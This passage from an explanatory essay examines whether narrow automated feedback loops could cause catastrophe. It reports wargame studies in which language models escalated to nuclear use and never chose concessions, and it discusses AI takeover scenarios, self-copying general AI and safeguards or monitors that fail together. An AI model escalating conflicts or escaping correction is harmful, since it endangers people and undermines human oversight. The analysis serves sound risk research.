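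*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tests later models in a more elaborate game. Two nuclear powers choose their moves at the same time, and each announces an intention that it need not follow. Occasionally an "accident" replaces a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent can't tell it was an accident. The table shows how often each model reached a given level across 21 games. Each percentage is a share of only 14 attempts, counting both sides when a model played itself.

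| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war but reached it twice, when the accident rule turned an already extreme move into the most extreme one. Gemini chose it once. After any nuclear move, including a threat, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

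GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Every game also had a winner, which may have encouraged losing players to take risks that a real government would avoid.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) replaced the game with single multiple-choice questions. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, the share of answers in favour of threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats, and actual use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers.

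When a model faced the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer each time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent of cases, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), though some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy.

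These rates are poor forecasts of what governments would do. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) explicitly does not claim that models behave like leaders or states. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, although they cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Rivera and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the models may have learned from a literature that discusses escalation more than restraint.

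The experiments also can't show how fast a conflict would grow. Countries in Rivera's simulation acted once per simulated day, and Jensen's questions didn't include an opponent who could respond. At most, the two games suggest that a loop between such models could have a high gain.

That could matter even if models only give advice. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of American commanders in Europe asking a model how to deter Russia after recent troop movements. If the models advising both sides tended to recommend threats, the conflict could escalate even with leaders approving every step, though at human speed.

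### How much force people still control

The strongest reason to doubt that a flash war could become nuclear is that people still decide whether to launch. Jensen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep making that decision. The American and Chinese presidents also agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes.

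Governments also have good reasons to pause. Retaliating against a false alarm may start a war that destroys them, a far greater loss than the profit a trading firm may lose to a faster rival by waiting. Faster computers would also save little time compared with the flight time of land-based missiles. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, commanders used their few minutes to look for confirmation of an attack.

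However, the pledges cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the warnings and advice that shape it. They also don't cover conventional weapons, some of which have been able to fire without human approval for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, lists the Phalanx guns and Aegis system that protect warships, the Patriot air defense system, and Harpy-type drones that wait in the air for a target. Most of these shoot down incoming weapons, which gives the other side less reason to fire back than an attack on its territory would. Drones that seek out targets could produce a stronger feedback loop.

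The demand for automation has continued. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, clashed with the AI company Anthropic over fully automated weapons. The article concerns three American F-15s that Kuwaiti forces shot down by mistake that March. Early reports differed on whether a Patriot battery or a fighter jet was responsible, so the incident is not yet evidence about automation.

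A person's presence does not guarantee much control. American policy has long required "positive human control" of systems such as Patriot, but Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, says that nobody has clearly defined the term. He argues that such a system is fully automatic in practice if its crew is poorly trained, and that people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment.

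A flash war is therefore most plausible where machines can act and respond within seconds, as in cyberattacks or close-range drone fighting. It might stay small, since drones run out and commanders can hold back heavier weapons. The danger would be greater if a fast exchange disrupted a network that also carried nuclear warnings or orders, because the side that relied on the network could mistake the disruption for preparation for a first strike.

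Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an agreement between rivals on incidents involving autonomous systems. Such an agreement could set out how each side would signal that an attack was accidental, but the other side would need time to receive the message and a reason to believe it.

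## What these cases show about catastrophic risk

Narrow automated systems might be able to cause a global catastrophe even if nobody builds a machine that understands what it is doing. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A harmful feedback loop needs no general intelligence.
2. It can do its damage before people can stop it.
3. Society increasingly depends on tightly coupled automation.
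4. Some loop of this kind could do harm that is both global and irreversible.

*Tight coupling* means that parts are connected with so little slack or delay that trouble in one reaches the others before anyone can act. History supports the premises about intelligence and speed well, but it only partly supports the premise about dependence. It contains no example of a loop causing harm that was both global and irreversible.

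### How well history supports the premises

In the portfolio insurance, AT&T and 2003 blackout cases, nobody intended the growth, and the losses were real. These cases therefore meet the stricter test that the booksellers' programs and the Slammer worm failed. None of the machines had any general understanding, but people were often part of the loop. In 1987 investors chose whether to follow their models, and in 1990 callers probably redialled. The loop that kept Amazon Web Services overloaded in 2025 ran almost entirely between machines.

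The evidence on speed is also strong, but it mostly concerns the last phase of each event. With automation, people often have hours to act before that phase but see no sign that they need to. The final collapse in the 2003 blackout took minutes, but people could have prevented it earlier that afternoon.

Dependence is harder to measure. Reid and colleagues report that organisations are rapidly deploying AI agents, and more deployment usually means more dependence, though not always tighter coupling. A company that lets an agent order its supplies but keeps a month's stock can survive a week of bad orders. Engineers have also deliberately loosened some connections by adding trading pauses and limits on retries. The cases so far include no measurement of whether society as a whole has become more tightly coupled.

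None of these events came close to the global and irreversible harm described in the premise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if it affects roughly 10 per cent of the world's population but allows an eventual recovery, and as existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. The 2003 blackout affected less than 1 per cent of the world's population, mostly for a few days. Slammer spread across the internet in minutes, but its effects were temporary. The two 737 MAX crashes did irreversible harm to the people on board and their families, but the harm was not global.

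Epidemics are a better precedent. A germ copies itself without understanding anything, and infected people pass it to others. Grey and Segerie list the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the influenza of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people. A loop with no intelligence can therefore do harm on this scale, although humanity recovered both times. The comparison is limited because a germ harms people directly, while a trading program can harm them only through something they depend on.

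Software would need a similar reach. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, consider a computer virus that uses narrow AI to adapt to different machines and trick people into installing it. They say it could become a global risk if the hardware it infects is spread around the world or can act globally. Infecting only a few systems might be enough if they controlled nuclear weapons. These are conditions for a catastrophe, not evidence that one is likely, and someone would probably have to create the virus deliberately.

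Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* also focuses mainly on deliberate misuse, such as an expert using a narrow biological model to develop a weapon. If the weapon were contagious, the epidemic would be the runaway process, and the AI would only have helped to trigger it. The article accepts that the risk of losing control of AI depends on general intelligence.

### Accidents that follow from a system's design

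In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are tightly coupled, meaning that faults spread quickly from one part to another, and so complex that small faults in separate parts can combine in ways nobody foresaw. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough that engineers can list most of the ways it might fail. A university is complex, but someone can usually correct a mistake in one department before it spreads. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called its accidents "normal" because they follow from its design, even if they are rare.

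Such systems put conflicting demands on their operators. Operators need to improvise when faults combine unexpectedly, but tight coupling leaves them no time to do so and requires fixed, rehearsed responses. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds more ways for parts to interact. The automatic failover at Amazon Web Services, which removed working equipment, fits this description closely.

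Perrow's theory explains why accidents keep happening but explains little about how large they can get. It is also hard to test, since almost any system looks complex and tightly coupled after it has failed. The theory would support the argument about catastrophe only if the tightly coupled system were itself global or controlled something global.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom draws three lessons from the 2010 Flash Crash. The first is that simple programs can interact in complicated and unexpected ways. The second is that capable professionals can give a program an instruction based on a normally sound assumption, here that high trading volume meant plenty of buyers, and the program will keep following it after the assumption fails. The third is that automation also helped end the crash, because the exchange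 had installed an automatic pause for events too fast for people to handle.

An automatic stop installed in advance helps only if it stops the right people. Trading firms' own automatic pauses made the crash in individual shares worse.

Bostrom calls his retelling of the crash a digression and does not use it as evidence that superintelligent AI would be dangerous. The programs were not particularly intelligent, he writes, and the threat they posed was "fundamentally different" from the one the book goes on to discuss. A program with a faulty assumption keeps running whatever the consequences, but it doesn't look for ways around the people trying to stop it.

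### Failures that society might not recover from

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways ordinary failures could become permanent. In the slow one, AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can measure, such as reported crime instead of actual crime, and people gradually lose influence over where society is heading.

The fast route is a *correlated automation failure*, in which many automated systems fail together. Christiano expects it to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems respond badly to the shock, which makes conditions more unusual. Other systems begin to fail too because the conditions are now unlike those in their training. People panic, and the institutions that would organise a response stop working normally.

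These failures can spread through systems that have no goals or understanding. But Christiano thinks the main difference from a normal accident comes afterwards, when people face powerful AI systems that seek influence, understand the world in detail, and are too sophisticated to remove. The scenario therefore supports the idea that automated failures can spread, but gives much less support to the idea that narrow systems could make them permanent.

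Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, looks for the danger in processes that continue no matter who carries them out. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch compares these processes to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off will probably rejoin the others, so the group still arrives.

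Critch's main example is the *Production Web*. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. This competition is the feedback loop that keeps the process going. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and need fewer people. Their goods are cheap and plentiful, so regulators have trouble showing that anyone has been harmed. By the time people realise that the companies are using up land, water and air that humans need, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. In other versions, engineering is automated before management, or banks keep up by automating themselves, but the result is the same.

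The booksellers' loop was much easier to stop, because changing either program would have ended it. In the Production Web, a company that slows down loses business to another. Critch therefore thinks that society must reduce the competitive pressure as well as make individual AI systems safe.

One objection to Critch's story is that an automated company could serve its human owners faithfully and still compete just as well. If most companies did so, the owners could use their profits and votes to protect the air and water. The story works only if the companies' real objectives differ from their owners' or the owners cannot act together. The second condition is familiar from pollution and overfishing. The historical cases include smaller examples, such as trading firms that each paused to protect themselves but harmed the market. Those episodes lasted minutes, so they don't show that such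 a process could continue for years against widespread opposition.

#### Damage that builds up over time

A catastrophe might also have no single cause. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual *decisive* scenario, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden disaster, with an *accumulative* one. In the second, AI causes many smaller harms that gradually weaken the economy, politics and public trust. A shock that society could once have absorbed then sets off failures that spread between these systems and end in collapse.

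Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040 where fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Some of the harms reinforce themselves. For example, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

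Whether harm accumulates depends on how fast people repair it. Suppose AI does d units of damage to institutions each year, and people repair a fraction r of the existing damage each year. The damage eventually settles at

total damage = d / r

If d is 10 and people repair half the damage each year, the total settles at 20 units. If they repair only a tenth, it approaches 100. A society that can withstand 50 units would be safe in the first case but would pass its limit after seven years in the second, although AI does the same amount of harm each year. If the damage also slows repairs, as it might when people stop trusting the institutions that carry them out, the total could rise further.

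Kasirzadeh does not estimate where the critical threshold lies and leaves that to other research. The 2003 power grid failure is a limited parallel, since each lost line used up spare capacity until one more failure led to collapse. Engineers can measure the capacity of a line, but nobody has a comparable measure for public trust or democratic institutions, so it is hard to tell a society close to collapse from one far from it.

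### Why past runaways stayed limited

The sceptics' best evidence is that every past runaway ended. Slammer ran out of machines to infect, forced sellers ran out of shares, and engineers restarted the grids. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that exponential growth in a finite system cannot continue for ever, and that narrow systems cause harm only within particular domains, so even dire consequences are limited in scope.

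Both points are right, but a limit protects people only if the growth reaches it before the damage is done. Slammer stopped only after infecting nearly every vulnerable machine. The Brookings article itself describes a lake that someone fills by doubling the amount of water added every 18 months. After 80 years the lake is 40 feet deep, and five years later it is full. The limit on its growth would not help anyone living on the lake bed. Similarly, a feedback loop that stays within one domain could still be catastrophic if that domain is nuclear weapons rather than online bookselling.

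Recovery often depended on help from places the runaway had not reached. Spain used power from France and Morocco to restart its grid. In October 1987 the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash that no seller could have provided. People recovered from past runaways partly because they were local, so those recoveries are weak evidence that people could recover from a global one, which would leave no unaffected place to send help.

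The record can also understate how close a failure came to spreading. Suppose an outside shock disables one of 100 services. A second stops if one other is down, a third stops if two are down, and so on. All 100 fail. But if the second service has a backup that lets it survive the loss of one other, no more services fail. The record would then show one failed service and 99 healthy ones, even though one backup had prevented a total failure. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same kind of calculation in 1978 to explain why similar crowds can behave so differently.

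There have been too few large runaways to rule out a small chance of catastrophe. If each of 20 independent events had a 10 per cent chance of causing a global disaster, there would still be a 12 per cent chance that none would cause one. If the risk were 1 per cent each time, that chance would be 82 per cent.

Survivorship bias further weakens the evidence. If a runaway loop had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study it, so the historical record cannot include such an event. This applies only to extinction or something close to it. People would have recorded a runaway that killed a tenth of the world's population, so the absence of any such record is evidence that these events are not common. In the other direction, the known cases make loops look more dangerous than they usually are, because companies mostly publish reports on serious outages and small loops that die out attract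 no attention.

### Whether institutions learn fast enough

Institutions have learned from past runaways. Jacobson's changes still protect the internet, exchanges introduced market-wide halts after 1987, and American reliability rules for power grids became mandatory after 2003. Some organisations manage dangerous technology with few accidents. Critch agrees with the computer scientist Tom Dietterich that AI developers should learn from these *high-reliability organisations*, which use feedback loops to catch errors early.

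Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view of AI in general. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and argues that it will transform the economy slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Their 2026 essay in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* answers a critic who wants to restrict which models companies can release. The critic accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far, but fears that dangerous abilities could quickly appear in many fields. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to improve *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, without such restrictions.

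Resilience is a good defense against runaway loops because nobody has to predict the trigger. A grid with spare capacity can survive the loss of a line whether a tree or a computer fault caused it. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. If governments don't pay for it, the argument that society can adapt can't be treated as a forecast, only as a recommendation to invest.

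*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some of their predictions about AI's abilities in forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. Such failures suggest that institutions may have less time to adapt than Narayanan and Kapoor expected, though they don't prove that institutions will adapt too slowly.

People also learned most of these lessons after the damage, and some of the lessons were too narrow. Knight Capital did not check its other systems after its loss in 2011, and a second 737 MAX crashed after Boeing told airlines about MCAS. Christiano adds that preventing small failures could leave society without medium-sized warnings, so people might have no reason to pay for expensive precautions until a very large failure occurred.

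People can learn from a mistake only if someone survives it. Grey and Segerie conclude that people must prevent existential risks and cannot rely on reacting to them. They also note that researchers consider an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation possible but extremely unlikely. Even severe failures of automation would probably leave survivors with knowledge, tools and a chance to rebuild.

### How easy narrow systems are to correct

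A narrow system doesn't try to avoid being switched off. In a discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* (2021), the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Christiano why people couldn't keep working on the problem and replace faulty AI systems with better ones. Ngo also considered the risk that a single AI system might come to run an essential service such as the internet or the electricity grid. He thought this problem was fairly predictable and that society's normal methods would deal with it because people already distrust AI.

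Christiano replied that people might fail to find a better system, perhaps because the problem is very hard or because they start too late. Progress could be so fast that serious investment begins only a few years before AI transforms the world. By the time people tried to replace the systems, they might not be able to. But Christiano also said that the scenario had never distinguished narrow systems from other kinds. Ngo later removed a section that had treated the scenario as an argument about narrow AI.

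Ngo and Christiano also discussed whether Facebook's news feed steers the future. Ngo thought it did in a weak sense, by increasing political polarisation. Christiano compared it to a toaster, which steers the world towards more toast. A better toaster makes better toast but is no better at overcoming people who want less of it. By contrast, a system that chose its actions for their long-term effects would become harder to oppose as it improved. On this view, improving most of the systems in the historical cases would not make them harder to oppose.

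A system can be hard to correct even if it has no goals of its own and doesn't resist. MCAS kept pushing the nose down after each correction by the pilots because its sensor was still giving a false reading. No single person could have switched off Slammer, because it was running on tens of thousands of machines with different owners. An automated grid or payment system could be even harder to switch off, because people would depend on it and suffer as soon as it stopped.

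People become more dependent on a machine if they lose the skills it has replaced. *How might things go wrong even without an agentic AI?* gives the example of drivers who rely on self-driving cars. They get less practice, so they are less able to take control when the car makes a mistake. The page offers no measurements, but a related problem appeared in the 2010 Flash Crash, when firms that went back to trading by hand could cover only some of their usual shares. A manual fallback that handles a tenth of normal activity may be enough to keep a stock market running for an afternoon, but not to supply food for a month.

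Whether people can recover depends partly on how long they can manage without the system, so a small loss of skill that prolongs a temporary failure can cause permanent harm. For example, a hospital with three days of fuel keeps its power if the grid restarts in two days, but loses it if the restart takes four days because too few people know how to do it by hand.

#### Safeguards that fail together

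Backups protect a system best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose an AI system has three safeguards, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand times. But if half of each safeguard's failures come from a flaw that all three share, they fail together about 5 per cent of the time, or fifty times as often. Dung and Mai (2025) make this point about methods for keeping AI systems safe, since developers increasingly combine several imperfect ones.

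Shared flaws are also hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* explains that when several agents use the same model, an unusual input can lead them all to the same wrong answer, and none of them raises an alarm. To the people monitoring them, this looks like independent checks that agree. Similarly, in the AT&T failure, every switch that might have served as a backup contained the same error.

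The strongest reply to the argument that narrow systems are easy to replace is that the same flaw can disable many of them at once. Replacing one system is simple if the others are working, but much harder if they have failed too. Using safeguards and fallbacks with different designs would be a practical remedy, regardless of who is right about catastrophe. It would cost more, because companies save money by using the same design everywhere.

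### Loops that make AI more capable

Self-improving AI involves a different kind of loop, because each improvement could make the system better at making the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna (2015) considers such an explosion fairly likely but not inevitable, and thinks that general AI would be dangerous even without one. For example, general AI could copy itself onto thousands of computers, and human institutions might respond too slowly even if the AI took months or years to overtake people.

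AI can contribute to its own improvement without progress getting faster. For progress to accelerate, each gain in research ability must yield more than a proportionate further gain. Let A be the ability of AI to do AI research, and suppose that it improves at the rate

yearly change in A = k × A^p

where k is a constant. If p is 1, doubling A also doubles the rate of improvement, so A keeps doubling in the same amount of time. If p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate, and each doubling is quicker than the last. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer, because new improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes eight months.

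| p | Time for each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 13.4 years |
| 1 | The same | 6.7 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.9 years |
| 2 | Half as long | 1.3 years |

The value of p may change over time, and small differences matter a great deal. Other parts of research can also slow AI progress. If people still have to do a fifth of the work at their usual speed, making everything else instantaneous would speed up research only fivefold. Experiments also need computing power and time, which more capable software does not automatically provide.

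In July 2025 the Brookings article reported no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician, but that assessment is out of date. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that by October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

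Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu seemed to give AI more credit the following month. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, help from AI may have kept progress steady without speeding it up. The situation may also have changed between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant something broader than the company had measured. Neither statement gives a value for p. A steadily rising index isn't enough to calculate one either, because the rise also depends on how the index measures capability and how much computing power and staff the company added.

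The 2010 Flash Crash provides little evidence about what would happen if AI began improving itself. The programs sold faster as the crash went on, but they did not become better at trading, so the crash doesn't show whether AI research gets easier or harder as AI improves. Its speed is therefore no reason to expect AI to improve quickly, nor does the quick recovery suggest that people could easily stop AI that was improving itself. A five-second trading pause helped end the crash because the programs were no better at getting around it at 2:45 p.m. than they had been at 2:32.
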